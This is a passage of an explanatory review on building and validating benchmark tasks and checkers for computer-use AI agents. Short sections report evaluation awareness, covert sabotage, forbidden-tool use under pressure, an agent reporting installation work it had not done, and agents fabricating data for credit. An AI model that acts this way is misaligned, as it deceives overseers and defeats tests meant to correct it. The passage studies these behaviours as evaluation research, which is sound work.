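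A separate detector checks for signs that records are synthetic, such as customers called Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, timestamps at identical intervals, or the same sentence in hundreds of records. Eon generated 23 companies and revised the generator five times. The companies' average score rose from 61.8 to 97.0, and the lowest score rose from 48.6 to 92.8. The share of records that the detector flagged as synthetic fell from 55.2% to zero.

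Eon set the targets and built the detector, then revised the generator to fix whatever scored worst. The companion paper lists 13 targets. Seven come from industry statistics and operational experience, three describe only the general shape of the data, and three are estimates. The generator and the scorecard use the same list, so the higher score shows that the data came to match Eon's description of a company, not that the description is accurate. Eon had no real company's records to compare with. The researchers tested each change on a seed they hadn't used during development, but they scored that data against the same targets. They also acknowledge that a stronger detector might recognise the templated text.

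These scores don't cover the internal databases that the language model designed. For those, Eon trains a classifier to distinguish each table from a copy with every column shuffled separately. Shuffling the invoice workbook this way would keep the amounts, dates and statuses but break any relationship between them. If the classifier can't distinguish the two versions, the table lacks the relationships specified in the design.

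Gruenbaum and colleagues then tested nine models on 33 questions about one generated company, three times each. The models used software tools instead of a screen and mouse. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 76.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini the least, at 42.4%, but only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically reliable. On average, the models correctly answered 92.6% of simple filtering questions and 3.7% of questions that required several linked steps. Every model worked with the same finished company, so we can't tell from these results whether the improvements in realism affected scores.

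### Real files may not belong together

*Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with real files instead. A model extracts an office task from each of 10,000 web documents, along with the types of file the task would need. The model then searches the web for public files that fit. About 2,200 documents drop out at the first stage and about 3,800 during the search, leaving roughly 4,000 tasks.

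Real files on the same topic may not fit together because they concern different companies, dates or assumptions. For the invoice task, a search could find one company's invoices and another company's client list, with no clients in common. Pan and colleagues don't report how many of the losses came from such mismatches. Their search prompt covers whether each file is relevant and useful, but not whether the files agree, so some mismatches also remain in the finished tasks. When they checked 100 finished tasks by hand, the files were compatible in 95, and an agent could complete 85 from the instruction and files. One of the mismatched tasks combined specifications for graphics processors with data on specialised Bitcoin-mining chips.

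*WorkGenesis* (2026) uses generated files to fill gaps in a set of real ones. A model identifies what is missing, such as a price list for the products in a real catalogue, and writes a file to match. A manifest lists the files each new one was based on and any facts taken from the web, so a reviewer can trace a contradiction to its source.

Pan and colleagues also measured how much real files help in training. They made a second version of 1,000 tasks with model-generated files and trained a small model on each version. They tested both models on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI. The model trained on real files scored 43.3 and the one trained on generated files scored 41.4, up from 32.4 before training. Generated files gave more than four-fifths of the improvement that real files did. The remaining gap could partly be chance, because there was only one training run per version.

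The amount of work differed much more. The stronger model that produced the example solutions averaged 20.4 tool calls per task with real files and 8.0 with generated ones. A test that uses only tidy generated files may therefore make agents look more capable than they would be in a real office.

### When a model recognises a test

An agent might also recognise from artificial files that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. Because *EvalDetectBench* asked them directly, the result shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they consider whether they are being tested while working. The records were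 whole conversations and coding sessions, so the study doesn't show how much files contribute.

SEABENCH bans 555 phone numbers, which removes one obvious clue that its files are synthetic. But every snapshot has exactly six records, which may be another clue because it resembles the regularities Eon's detector looks for.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous requests to control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't establish that suspicion made it safer, because the requests that seem like tests may also be the easiest to refuse. In one episode, a model guessed that it was in a simulated test, decided that it was probably supposed to pour a substance, and poured it. The models rarely commented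 on the simulation itself, even though the camera images were not photorealistic.

Other researchers have changed the model's reasoning or the environment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero. If the agents had been behaving well only because they recognised the tests, greater realism should have increased sabotage. But because the nudges also changed, the study can't show that realism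 alone caused the drop.

Most of these studies concern unsafe behaviour rather than ordinary office tasks such as adding up invoices. For office tasks, there is stronger evidence that realistic files matter because they take more work to read. Recognising a test could still affect the result if an agent has learned the conventions of generated tests, such as always including exactly three matching invoices, and stops searching after the third.

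## Showing that a task can be done

A task can be impossible even when its files look realistic and agree with one another. For example, the invoice workbook might be in a folder that the agent's account can't change. A task is solvable only if the agent can reach a correct outcome with the tools and permissions it has, within any limit on the number of steps. A task that takes at least 300 clicks can't be solved in a test that stops after 100.

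One run that ends in a correct outcome proves that a task is solvable. Such runs take time and money, so builders often settle for weaker evidence.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it shows | Fault in the invoice task that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The setup script runs without an error | The machine reached some state | The workbook has no payment status column |
| A script can build a finished state | A file that the checker accepts can exist | The agent has no way to edit H1 |
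| A reference solution works through permitted actions | At least one route leads from the start to the result | The instruction leaves out something that the solution's author knew |
| An agent or person completes the task from the instruction alone | The instruction and the machine contain enough to do it | The checker accepted a wrong total |

Someone completing a task after seeing only the instruction is better evidence that it can be done than a reference solution, because the solution's author already knows what the task is supposed to mean. OSWorld therefore had each task attempted by two colleagues who hadn't prepared it.

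### A finished file doesn't show how to make it

A script can create a finished file that an agent working through the spreadsheet program could never produce. For example, a Python script can put 5,500 in H1 even if the sheet is locked. It can also add Excel features that LibreOffice has no menu for, or run with administrator rights and save its result where the agent can't.

If the agent is allowed to run Python, a script that edits the starting file is almost a reference solution. But *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) presents more than 10,000 tasks in which a model judge gives zero to any run that edits a program's data files directly instead of using its interface. Under that rule, a script that writes the finished file doesn't show that the task can be done in a way the agent is allowed to use.

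The script may not even start from the agent's file. In one example from CUA-Gym, the agent has to add leading zeros to employee numbers so that each has five digits. The script for the finished state creates a new workbook instead of opening the starting one, then enters the same five numbers and writes the formulas beside them.

Suppose a builder made the invoice task this way, and the finished copy listed $1,850 for an invoice that was $1,950 in the agent's copy. The finished copy would give a total of $5,500, but the correct total for the agent's file would be $5,600, so every careful agent would fail.

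Wang and colleagues give their coding agents conflicting advice about this. Their LibreOffice Calc guide says to copy the starting file and then modify it, which would prevent the problem, but the coding agent's main instructions forbid loading or copying files from the starting machine.

### How CUA-Gym builds a task

CUA-Gym, published in May 2026, has one of the most fully described procedures for generating and testing tasks. It uses several language-model agents, and gives the files and the checker to different ones:

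1. A model writes the instruction and a longer description, which covers what the machine must contain and what the correct result is.
2. An *orchestrator*, an agent that coordinates the others and writes no scripts, starts two virtual machines.
3. A coding agent called the *generator* writes two scripts. The first prepares one machine as the tested agent will find it. The second puts the other machine into the finished state.
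4. Another coding agent, the *discriminator*, writes the checker. It has no access to the generator's scripts or working folder.
5. The system runs the checker on both machines.
6. If the result is unsatisfactory, the discriminator writes a review and the generator revises its scripts. The system rejects the task after five unsuccessful rounds.

A task passes this loop if it meets five conditions:

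- The script for the initial state runs without an error.
- The script for the finished state runs without an error.
- The checker gives the finished state exactly 1.
- The checker gives the initial state exactly 0.
- The checker's code contains none of six forbidden shortcuts.

Requiring a score of 0 at the start removes tasks that are already complete, such as formatting a config.json file that is neatly formatted to begin with. It also rules out points for anything that was true from the start. The four-check invoice example in the first section would fail this requirement, because an agent that did nothing scored 2/4 on it. In CUA-Gym, a check that the workbook still exists can be a precondition for any points, but it can't earn points itself.

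The forbidden shortcuts are ways for a checker to award points without checking anything. For example, it might set a variable called `chart_verified` to true without looking at the chart, return a fixed score, or give points for a file's existence without reading it. A program searches the checker's code for these patterns. This search doesn't show whether a real check tests the right thing. Finding that out requires further tests on wrong outcomes.

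One of the paper's examples shows how the loop repairs a task. The agent has to store two named scenarios, "Optimistic" and "Pessimistic", in a budget workbook. In the first round, the generator gave both scenarios the pessimistic figures. The checker awarded 0.30 for the names and 0.35 for the pessimistic values, but nothing for the optimistic ones, so the finished state scored 0.65. The review identified the incorrect values, the generator replaced them, and the next version scored 1. According to Wang and colleagues, most tasks that need more than one round follow this pattern, in which the generator corrects a specific fault.

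They stop at five rounds because the tasks that remain mostly have ambiguous or impossible instructions, which further changes to the scripts won't fix.

### What separating the two authors achieves

If one agent writes both the finished state and the checker, the checker tends to repeat the steps that built the file instead of testing whether someone has done the task. Hiding the generator's scripts from the discriminator makes such repetition harder. The paper is inconsistent about what else the discriminator can see. In the pseudocode, it reads only the instruction, the description and the guide for the application. According to the access table, it can also inspect both machines through an interface that shows their contents but not the scripts that produced them.

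The main text and the agents' prompts agree with the table, so the discriminator probably sees the machines. This weakens the separation, because an author who can look at the finished workbook can write a checker that treats whatever is in it as correct, including a mistake.

Both agents also receive the same description, which includes the expected answer. The prompt for writing descriptions gives "cell B15 should contain 342.50" as an example of the detail required. If the description gave $5,600 as the invoice total, the generator could enter 5,600 in the finished workbook and the discriminator could write a checker that looks for 5,600. The task would meet all five conditions even if the rows added up to $5,500.

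The feedback can also hide mistakes. When the finished state scores less than 1, the generator's instructions are to change that state to match what the checker expects. This is right when the finished state is wrong, as in the scenario example. But if the discriminator misreads "over $1,000" as "at least $1,000" and expects a total of $6,500, the generator may replace a correct $5,500 with $6,500, and the two agents will agree on the wrong answer.

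The loop is therefore good at finding slips, such as a copied value or a script that crashes. Passing it is much weaker evidence that the task can be done, because no agent has attempted the task yet.

### Votes and trial runs

Two filters follow the loop. In the first, several language models from different developers review each task and vote to keep it, reword its instruction or reject it. They can't change the files or the checker, so they have to reject any task that needs such a change. This stage removed about 3,100 tasks.

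In the second filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each remaining task several times. Wang and colleagues don't state how many. The checker scores each attempt, and a separate vision-language model judges the final screenshot. The average scores decide what happens next:

| Average scores | Interpretation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Both are 0 | The task may be unsolvable | Remove it |
| Both are 1 on the first attempt | The task may be too easy | Keep only some of these tasks |
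| They differ widely | The checker or the instruction may be faulty | Return it to the discriminator |
| They are close, and both lie between 0 and 1 | The task is suitable | Keep it |

Comparing the two scores can expose errors that the generator and discriminator share. If the checker's answer is $5,600 and a careful agent enters $5,500, the checker will give no credit for the total, while the vision model may approve the result. If the scores disagree, the task goes back for repair.

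However, a task can pass without any attempt earning full marks from the checker, because the checker gives partial credit. For example, if the checker gives each of an agent's four attempts 0.5 and the vision model approves two of them, both averages are 0.5 and the task passes.

This stage removed another 1,278 tasks and left 32,112. Together the two filters removed about 4,380 (12%) of the roughly 36,500 tasks that had passed the loop, so agreement between a finished state and a checker is not enough to show that a task can be done.

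The 12% leaves out tasks that the loop had already rejected and faults that both filters missed, and it includes tasks that were merely too easy, so it isn't the share of generated tasks that were faulty. The filter removed 3.8% of the tasks that reached the trial runs, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the removed tasks looked unsolvable.

### What the training results add

Wang and colleagues used 10,858 of the tasks to train two versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. On OSWorld-Verified, the smaller version's score rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger one's from 62.2% to 72.6%. The two models also improved by 3.7 and 2.0 percentage points on WebArena, a browser benchmark whose sites weren't in the training set.

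The tasks were evidently useful for training, but this is only indirect evidence that they were sound. An agent learns nothing from tasks that it always fails, so a training set could contain many impossible tasks and still produce a better agent. A more direct test would compare training on filtered tasks with training on the same number of unfiltered ones. Wang and colleagues instead compared training sets that differed in size and in number of applications. They also did each of the largest training runs only once, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

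Another figure in the paper is better evidence of solvability. To collect demonstrations, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each task in the training pool four times, and about half of all attempts earned full marks. So at least about half of the tasks had an attempt that their checkers counted as successful. The figure doesn't show which of the other tasks, if any, are impossible.

### When every attempt fails

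If an agent fails a task every time, a builder may conclude that the task is unsolvable. That doesn't follow. If an agent has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails five times in a row is

(1 − 0.2)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 33%

More attempts help, but not much when the task is very hard for the agent:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that 5 attempts all fail | Chance that 14 attempts all fail |
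|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | less than 0.01% |
| 20% | 33% | 4% |
| 10% | 59% | 23% |
| 5% | 77% | 49% |

A builder who discards every task that an agent fails five times in five attempts will therefore lose valid ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, 200 are hard, with a 20% chance of success per attempt, and 750 are easy, with an 80% chance. This rule would remove all 50 impossible tasks, about 66 hard ones and almost none of the easy ones. More than half of the discarded tasks would be valid but hard.

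Losing the hardest tasks matters less in training than in a benchmark, where those tasks will still distinguish agents when the models improve.

These calculations treat attempts as independent, which is often too optimistic. An agent that doesn't understand a menu may fail a hundred times for the same reason. The builder can then learn more by having a different model or a person try the task than by repeating the test.

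Limits on time and money can also make a solvable task look impossible. Aggarwal and colleagues tested agents on the 200 long tasks that make up the hardest part of the Gym-Anything collection, initially allowing each agent 500 steps or $5 per task, whichever ran out first. GPT-5.4 reached the $5 limit within about 100 steps and completed 3.0% of the tasks. With 2,000 steps and no limit on cost, it completed 27.5%, using an average of 242 steps and about $18 per attempt. A builder who had discarded every task GPT-5.4 failed under the original limits would have lost at least 49 that the model could do.

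A failed attempt is more useful if someone finds out why it failed. If the agent calculates 5,500 but can't type it into H1, that one failure shows that the sheet is locked. If the agent misreads the instruction or runs out of steps, the task may be fine. When every attempt at a task fails, a builder could keep the task if it has a working reference solution, and otherwise ask a person to attempt it.

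### Gym-Anything: auditing the setup

Aggarwal and colleagues put most of their effort into showing that the starting environment works. They set up 200 applications, including medical imaging, accounting and astronomy software. A coding agent installs each program, loads data into it and collects evidence of success, such as screenshots and logs. A second agent audits the evidence against a checklist, and can also read the scripts and run the environment. The first agent fixes the problems found in the audit, and the process repeats.

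The researchers added the audit because the first agent often stopped early or reported work that it hadn't done. It might leave a program on its installation screen, or use placeholder data where the instructions asked for real data. A screenshot shows the installation screen regardless of what the agent reported.

Unlike CUA-Gym's discriminator, the auditor has access to the same files as the agent it checks, and only their prompts differ. This access lets the auditor find faults in the scripts, but it may miss the same problems as the first agent. In a comparison on ten applications, an auditor based on a different model found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment than one based on the same model. For instance, the different-model auditor found that the patient records in a laboratory program were invented, although comments in the script attributed them to public health agencies.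 The same-model auditor had accepted the records as realistic. Most of the additional problems were minor, and both auditors found all the critical ones.

The individual tasks get a lighter check. For each application, an agent writes about five tasks and runs the software to test them. Another model then writes about 75 more from these examples without running the software. The system launches each new task, and a vision-language model compares the opening screen with the instruction. In a test on ten applications, 88.9% of tasks written from the examples passed this check, versus 55.2% of tasks written without them.

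Passing means only that the opening screen looks right, so an agent may still be unable to finish the task. A screenshot of the invoice workbook might show that it has no status column, but it probably wouldn't show that the sheet is locked or that a matching invoice further down has its date stored as text.

To collect demonstrations for training, Aggarwal and colleagues had the model Kimi K2.5 attempt each task up to four times. About 2,000 runs succeeded, from some 10,000 tasks, so at most a fifth of the tasks were completed at this stage. They kept the rest, whereas Wang and colleagues removed tasks that no attempt completed. Keeping uncompleted tasks preserves hard ones that a better agent could complete, but risks keeping impossible ones. For the 200 long tasks, people checked every setup by hand.

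### PropensityBench: searching for a path

For some tasks, a program can show that a solution exists without running an agent. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests whether models will use a forbidden tool when the safe one keeps failing. Its agents call software functions instead of clicking on a screen. Each function has fixed lists of the facts it needs and the facts it returns, so a program can work out which facts an agent could obtain.

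Suppose an agent has to send a payment reminder. The function that sends it needs a client number and an invoice number, but the agent knows only the client's name. The search would go like this:

1. The agent starts with the name "Harrow Ltd".
2. One function takes a client's name and returns the client number, so the agent can obtain that.
3. Another takes a client number and returns the number of the latest unpaid invoice, so the agent can obtain that too.
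4. The agent now has everything that the reminder function needs, and the task passes.

The program starts with *K*, the set of facts the agent has, and adds the output of every function whose inputs are already in *K*, repeating until *K* stops growing. The task passes if *K* contains everything the final function needs. If the invoice function also required an account code that no other function returned, the search would stop without an invoice number, and the system would regenerate that part of the scenario.

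This is stronger evidence than a few trial runs without a problem, because the search covers every possible order of calls. The search works only because the functions are simple. A spreadsheet program has no complete list of what each click requires and produces. For the invoice email task, a similar search could confirm that the files lead from the largest invoice to the client's name and then to an email address, but not that the email program can send the message.

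The result is also only as accurate as the description of the environment. In the actual test by Sehwag and colleagues, the safe function returns an error every time, even when the agent calls it correctly, and only the forbidden function can complete the task. Yet they write that their check guarantees that the intended path is always achievable.

The researchers do this on purpose, to see whether the agent will break the rules after repeated failures. The search therefore guarantees that an agent can gather what it needs to call the safe function, but not that it can finish the task safely. In an ordinary benchmark, this mismatch between the description and the running software would be a serious fault.

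### Tasks that are meant to be impossible

Like OSWorld, WindowsWorld includes impossible tasks and gives an agent credit for reporting that it can't do them. WindowsWorld has 12, which make up its fourth difficulty level. They involve missing files, web addresses that don't work or accounts that the agent can't log in to.

Showing that a task is impossible is harder than showing that it is possible, because a builder has to rule out every route instead of finding one. One WindowsWorld task at this level asks the agent to download "the latest hosts template" from Gitee, a code-sharing site, but doesn't name a project. An agent that found any suitable public file there could reasonably claim to have done the task. Another task refers to a user called nonexistent_user_2024 and a project called missing_project, so the agent can guess that the task is impossible without trying the address.

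Scores on impossible tasks also need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues report that an agent from the software company UiPath got 50% on the impossible tasks but only 4.64% overall. All but one of its successes were on impossible tasks, and the researchers explain that it often judges tasks to be incomplete. An agent that immediately declared every task impossible would get all 12 impossible tasks right and the other 169 wrong, scoring 6.6% overall. That is higher than 10 of the 18 combinations of agent and input type in the paper, which used models from late 2025. Testers should therefore report the two kinds of task separately and count how often an agent wrongly declares a possible task impossible.

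A file can also be missing by accident. Suppose the setup software fails to create invoices.xlsx, and an agent searches the machine and reports that the workbook doesn't exist. This report is correct and would earn full credit on a task labelled impossible, but it earns nothing here because the invoice task is labelled possible. Another agent might create its own invoices.xlsx with made-up figures and write their total in H1. A judge that checks only whether H1 contains a plausible total could give that agent full marks. Training on such a task would teach an agent to invent data instead of reporting a problem.

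A task meant to be impossible can also turn out to be possible. WindowsWorld merges files across tasks, so a file that should be missing from one task might be present because another task uses it. An agent that opened the file and did the work would then fail, because it was expected to give up.

A short check before each run can prevent both mistakes. The test software can confirm that every required file exists and opens, and that every file meant to be missing is absent. If the machine doesn't match the task's label, the tester should repair the task and run it again instead of recording a failure.

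## Testing the checker

A checker can give the wrong score even when the files are right and the task is solvable. The table shows four ways this could happen with cell H1, where the correct total is $5,500.

| Fault | Example in the invoice task | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the wrong place | The workbook has two sheets, and the checker reads H1 on whichever one was open when the agent saved the file | A correct total on the other sheet fails |
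| Demands an unstated format | The checker looks for the text "$5,500.00" | The number 5500 fails |
| Accepts only one valid result | The checker requires a typed number | A correct formula fails |
| Passes a wrong result | The checker accepts any number above zero | $8,600, which includes a paid invoice, passes |

Checkers written by language models seem more likely to reject valid results than to accept invalid ones. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 tasks, given only what an agent attempting the task would see. They ran the checkers on 4,993 prepared results, which included valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes and attempts to cheat. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted an average of 21% to 70% of the valid results and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. The tasks involved function calls, stored data and code changes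 instead of mouse and keyboard work, so the rates for desktop tasks may differ.

In one banking task, the model gave its checker a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. The checker rejected all nine valid results because they used that query. Models often tested their checkers, but some tested only solutions that fit the same mistaken assumption as the checker. Similarly, a model that writes a checker for a typed total in cell H1 will probably test it with a typed total, which won't reveal that the checker rejects formulas.

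Existing benchmarks also contain faulty checkers. Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of their 267 original tasks because of confirmed defects. In 35 of these, the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

### How OpenComputer builds its checkers

Wei and colleagues built the inspection tools for OpenComputer before they generated its 1,000 tasks. For each of the 33 applications, a coding agent writes an average of 17.7 commands that inspect the program's state. A command for LibreOffice Calc might return the value and formula in a given cell. Depending on the application, the commands query the running program, read its database or open its saved files. The agent tests the commands on the real program, with cases that should pass and cases that should fail, and repairs any commands that don't work.

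The system then creates the tasks:

1. A model proposes things that a user might want to do. It doesn't see the list of inspection commands, so that it won't propose only what is easy to check.
2. The system rejects proposals that are too simple, or for which it would be hard to generate coherent files.
3. It looks for a command that can inspect the outcome. If the program exposes the necessary information but no command reads it yet, the coding agent adds one.
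4. It generates the files and stores the task with its checks, an average of 6.9 per task.

The invoice task would probably pass both filters, since a model can generate a coherent workbook and code can read H1.

Inspection commands that pass their own tests may still fail on real work. Wei and colleagues therefore have a strong agent attempt about 15 fairly easy tasks in each application, and save the final state of each run. A model evaluator uses the record of the run to judge whether each requirement was met, and the checker judges the saved final state. If the results differ because of a fault in the checker, the system can change the checker, the inspection commands or their documentation, but not the run, the task or the expected outcome.

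In a test of this procedure on 450 calibration runs:

- 159 runs had at least one disagreement between the checker and the evaluator.
- The system traced 76 of these to the checker.
- It repaired 68 of the 76, including 47 in the first round, and left eight unrepaired after three rounds.

So about one in six of these simple tasks had a checker fault that the earlier tests had missed.

One fault involved darktable, a photo editor. An agent had to import three images, tag them and rate them. It did everything correctly, but the checker marked four of the ten requirements as failed, all concerning the tag. The checker looked for tag names in library.db, but darktable kept them in data.db, so the query produced an error, which the checker counted as a failure by the agent. Once the query pointed to data.db, all ten requirements passed.

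A checker counts as "repaired" when it agrees with the model evaluator, which can be wrong. If the checker and the evaluator share a misreading of the instruction, it will go unnoticed, as in CUA-Gym's loop. If only the evaluator misreads the instruction and the system attributes the disagreement to the checker, the repair will break a correct checker. Human grades are a better test. On 120 human-graded runs, the checkers' agreement with the grades rose from 85.2% to 94.1% after the repairs, so most of the repairs probably corrected real faults.

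### Code and a model judge on the same runs

Wei and colleagues also had a model judge grade those 120 runs. The repaired checkers agreed with people on 113 runs, and the judge agreed with people on 95. The difference was smaller for individual requirements, where the checkers agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. It is larger for whole tasks because one wrong decision about a requirement can change the verdict on the task.

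The judge had to rely on the agent's record and screenshots, which can hide small errors in a spreadsheet. In one example, an agent had to put "alpha" and "beta" in adjacent cells but typed both words into the first. The text spilled into the next cell and looked roughly right, especially in a reduced image with thin grid lines. Code that reads the workbook finds one filled cell and one empty one. In a screenshot of H1, the text "5500" could look like the number 5500, or a typed total like one calculated by a formula. A screenshot also doesn't show whether the saved file matches the screen.

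Screenshots are even less informative about an agent that works through typed commands. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) regraded GPT-5.5 on a set of desktop tasks with a judge that also read terminal output and records of the agent's actions. The model's score rose from the official 45.1% to 85.0%. Some of the increase may come from a more generous rule, which counted a task as done if any of three attempts succeeded.

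The OpenComputer comparison favours code in one respect, because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks that each had at least one requirement code couldn't verify reliably. In a diagram, for example, code can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes. A model judge might do better on such tasks.

### What a kappa of 0.83 means

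The kappa of 0.83 that Li and colleagues report for WindowsWorld's model judge on final results may look worse than the 94% agreement for OpenComputer's checkers, but the two numbers measure different things. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of runs on which the two graders agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own number of passes but assigned them to runs at random. Suppose human graders pass 10 of 100 runs. A judge that fails every run will agree with them 90% of the time, but its kappa will be 0.

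*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes an automatic detector of whether agents verified their work. Human reviewers answered "no" for 75 of 81 runs, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with them 93% of the time. The actual detector's raw agreement looked high, but its kappa was only 0.29.

The table shows how the conversion depends on the share of runs that pass, assuming that both graders pass the same share.

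| Share of runs passed | Agreement expected by chance | Agreement needed for a kappa of 0.83 | Kappa if agreement is 113 out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 96.9% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 68% | 94.6% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 50% | 91.5% | 0.88 |

The pass rates in the two human-graded samples probably differed, because the best agent in WindowsWorld completed about 20% of the tasks, while the three best agents in OpenComputer completed 59% to 68%. The WindowsWorld estimate also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.67 to 0.95.

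Even if both results were on the same scale, they would come from different judges grading different tasks. Most WindowsWorld tasks involve several applications, and their checks usually leave out calculated values. Li and colleagues also didn't use code to grade the runs their judge graded. So their result doesn't contradict OpenComputer's finding, which came from having the checkers and the judge grade the same runs.

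Model judges vary widely in how often they pass failed runs. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that two earlier judges for web tasks passed at least 45% and 22% of failed runs. Their own judge, which looks for the most relevant screenshots for each requirement, passed between 1% and 8%. They attribute about half of the improvement in kappa to better lists of requirements. Models writing these lists often added requirements that the task didn't state, which is the same mistake as writing a checker that requires a dollar sign.

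*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.94 for a model judge on tasks in 16 applications. Of 480 runs that the judge accepted, people considered 475 fully successful and five partly successful. In a sample of 480 runs that the judge rejected, 25 were successful. A good model judge can be accurate, but code is still better for H1 because it can read the exact value and give the same verdict every time.

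### Testing with wrong totals

Wang and colleagues test each CUA-Gym checker on the initial and finished states, which must score 0 and 1 respectively. This catches a checker that rejects everything, a fault behind 88% to 96% of the false rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed. But it can miss a checker that accepts wrong answers. Suppose a checker gives full marks for any number in cell H1. The cell is empty in the initial state, which scores 0, and contains 5,500 in the finished state, which scores 1. The checker passes both tests, but an agent could type 7 and get full marks.

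The wrong totals worked out earlier for the 20-row workbook make good additional tests, because each comes from a mistake that an agent could plausibly make. For each wrong total, the builder copies the finished workbook, enters the total in H1 and runs the checker on the copy.

| Content of H1 | Correct verdict | A faulty checker that this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fail | Passes everything |
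| 5,500, typed | Pass | Reads H2 |
| A formula that gives 5,500 | Pass | Requires a typed number |
| 5,500, displayed as $5,500.00 | Pass | Compares the displayed text with "5500" |
| 8,600, from ignoring payment status | Fail | Accepts any number |
| 6,500, from reading "over" as "at least" | Fail | Accepts either reading |
| 5,050, from swapping two digits | Fail | Allows an error of 10% |

The builder has to work out the correct verdicts from the instruction and the original rows. If the builder takes them from the checker, the tests will pass even when the checker is wrong. A checker that gives partial credit may still award points for, say, leaving the other cells unchanged, but its check on the total must fail for every wrong total.

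Another test is to change the invoices as well as H1. Suppose an agent accidentally changes the $3,100 invoice from "Paid" to "Unpaid" and then writes 8,600. A checker that recalculates the total from the agent's workbook will get 8,600 and accept the wrong answer. The checker should use the stored total or recalculate it from a protected copy of the original file.

Hu and colleagues encountered this problem in a collection of long tasks assembled from shorter ones. Their original checks mostly compared values within a single run, so a run that was wrong throughout could still pass. They set the expected values to those from a correct run, and also compared each run's final outputs and stored data with the correct ones. To test the revised checks, they changed values partway through a task, for example by moving a date by a week, scaling an amount or omitting a fee, and then ran the remaining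 steps.

They made 17,857 such changes to 417 candidate tasks and kept the 327 tasks in which the tests caught at least half of the changes. The tests caught 64% of the changes in the median task. Without the values from the correct run, the median fell to zero and only three tasks would have qualified. The tests missed 5,929 changes, but these weren't necessarily checker errors. A change counted as missed only if the final outputs and stored data still matched the correct run, so many of the altered values probably didn't affect the result.

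A checker can also reject every wrong result in its tests and still be too strict. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a checker that rejected all 28,808 wrong outputs in a stress test. But in an audit of 1,200 cases, it rejected six valid outputs that described the right three-dimensional surface with a different mesh. To catch this kind of error, the table for H1 includes a formula and a dollar format as well as wrong totals.

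Testing the checker on wrong results is especially important because existing audits can miss cases where a checker accepts them. Dong and colleagues examined only runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, so they measured false negatives but not false positives.

### EvoCowork: a correct answer, an empty folder and a broken file

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCOWORK*, applied a simple set of tests to all 240 tasks in a benchmark of office work. They ran each task's checker on three outputs:

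- the reference output, which should score 1
- an empty folder, which should score 0
- a corrupt package, with the right file names but meaningless contents, which should also score 0

All 240 reference outputs scored 1. Both bad outputs scored 0 on every presentation task and every task that combined several file types, but on some document and spreadsheet tasks at least one of them did not.

| Type of task (60 of each) | Gave credit for an empty folder | Gave credit for a corrupt package | Credit given |
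|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 0 | 0 | none |
| Document | 7 | 7 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Spreadsheet | 15 | 16 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Several file types | 0 | 0 | none |

In another 18 spreadsheet tasks, penalties in the checkers gave both bad outputs negative scores. All seven document tasks gave credit for leaving the input files unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would get that credit. CUA-Gym's rule against giving points for anything already true at the start would prevent this.

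The empty folder represents a common outcome. In the main tests, the required workbook was missing or empty in 7% to 67% of spreadsheet runs, depending on the model and the software running it. Some of those runs could therefore have earned points without delivering anything.

But an empty folder and a corrupt file are easy to recognise as wrong. A checker that accepted any number in H1 would pass all three tests. Liu and colleagues tried a more plausible fault on seven revised spreadsheet tasks, replacing formulas with fixed numbers. The scores fell to between 0.75 and 0.79, so the checkers deducted some credit for the missing formulas but still gave most of it. Whether that is appropriate depends on how much the user needs the workbook to update.

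People also graded 60 agent outputs of each of the four types. Automatic and human scores differed least for spreadsheets, by an average of 3.8 points out of 100, even though spreadsheet checkers had most often rewarded bad outputs. The difference was largest for presentations, at 9.6 points, although their checkers had passed all three tests on every task.

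## How errors in tasks distort scores

Some faulty tasks and checkers pass every test and end up in a published benchmark. Measuring how often they produce wrong verdicts requires grading the agents' runs again.

### An audit of 150 failures

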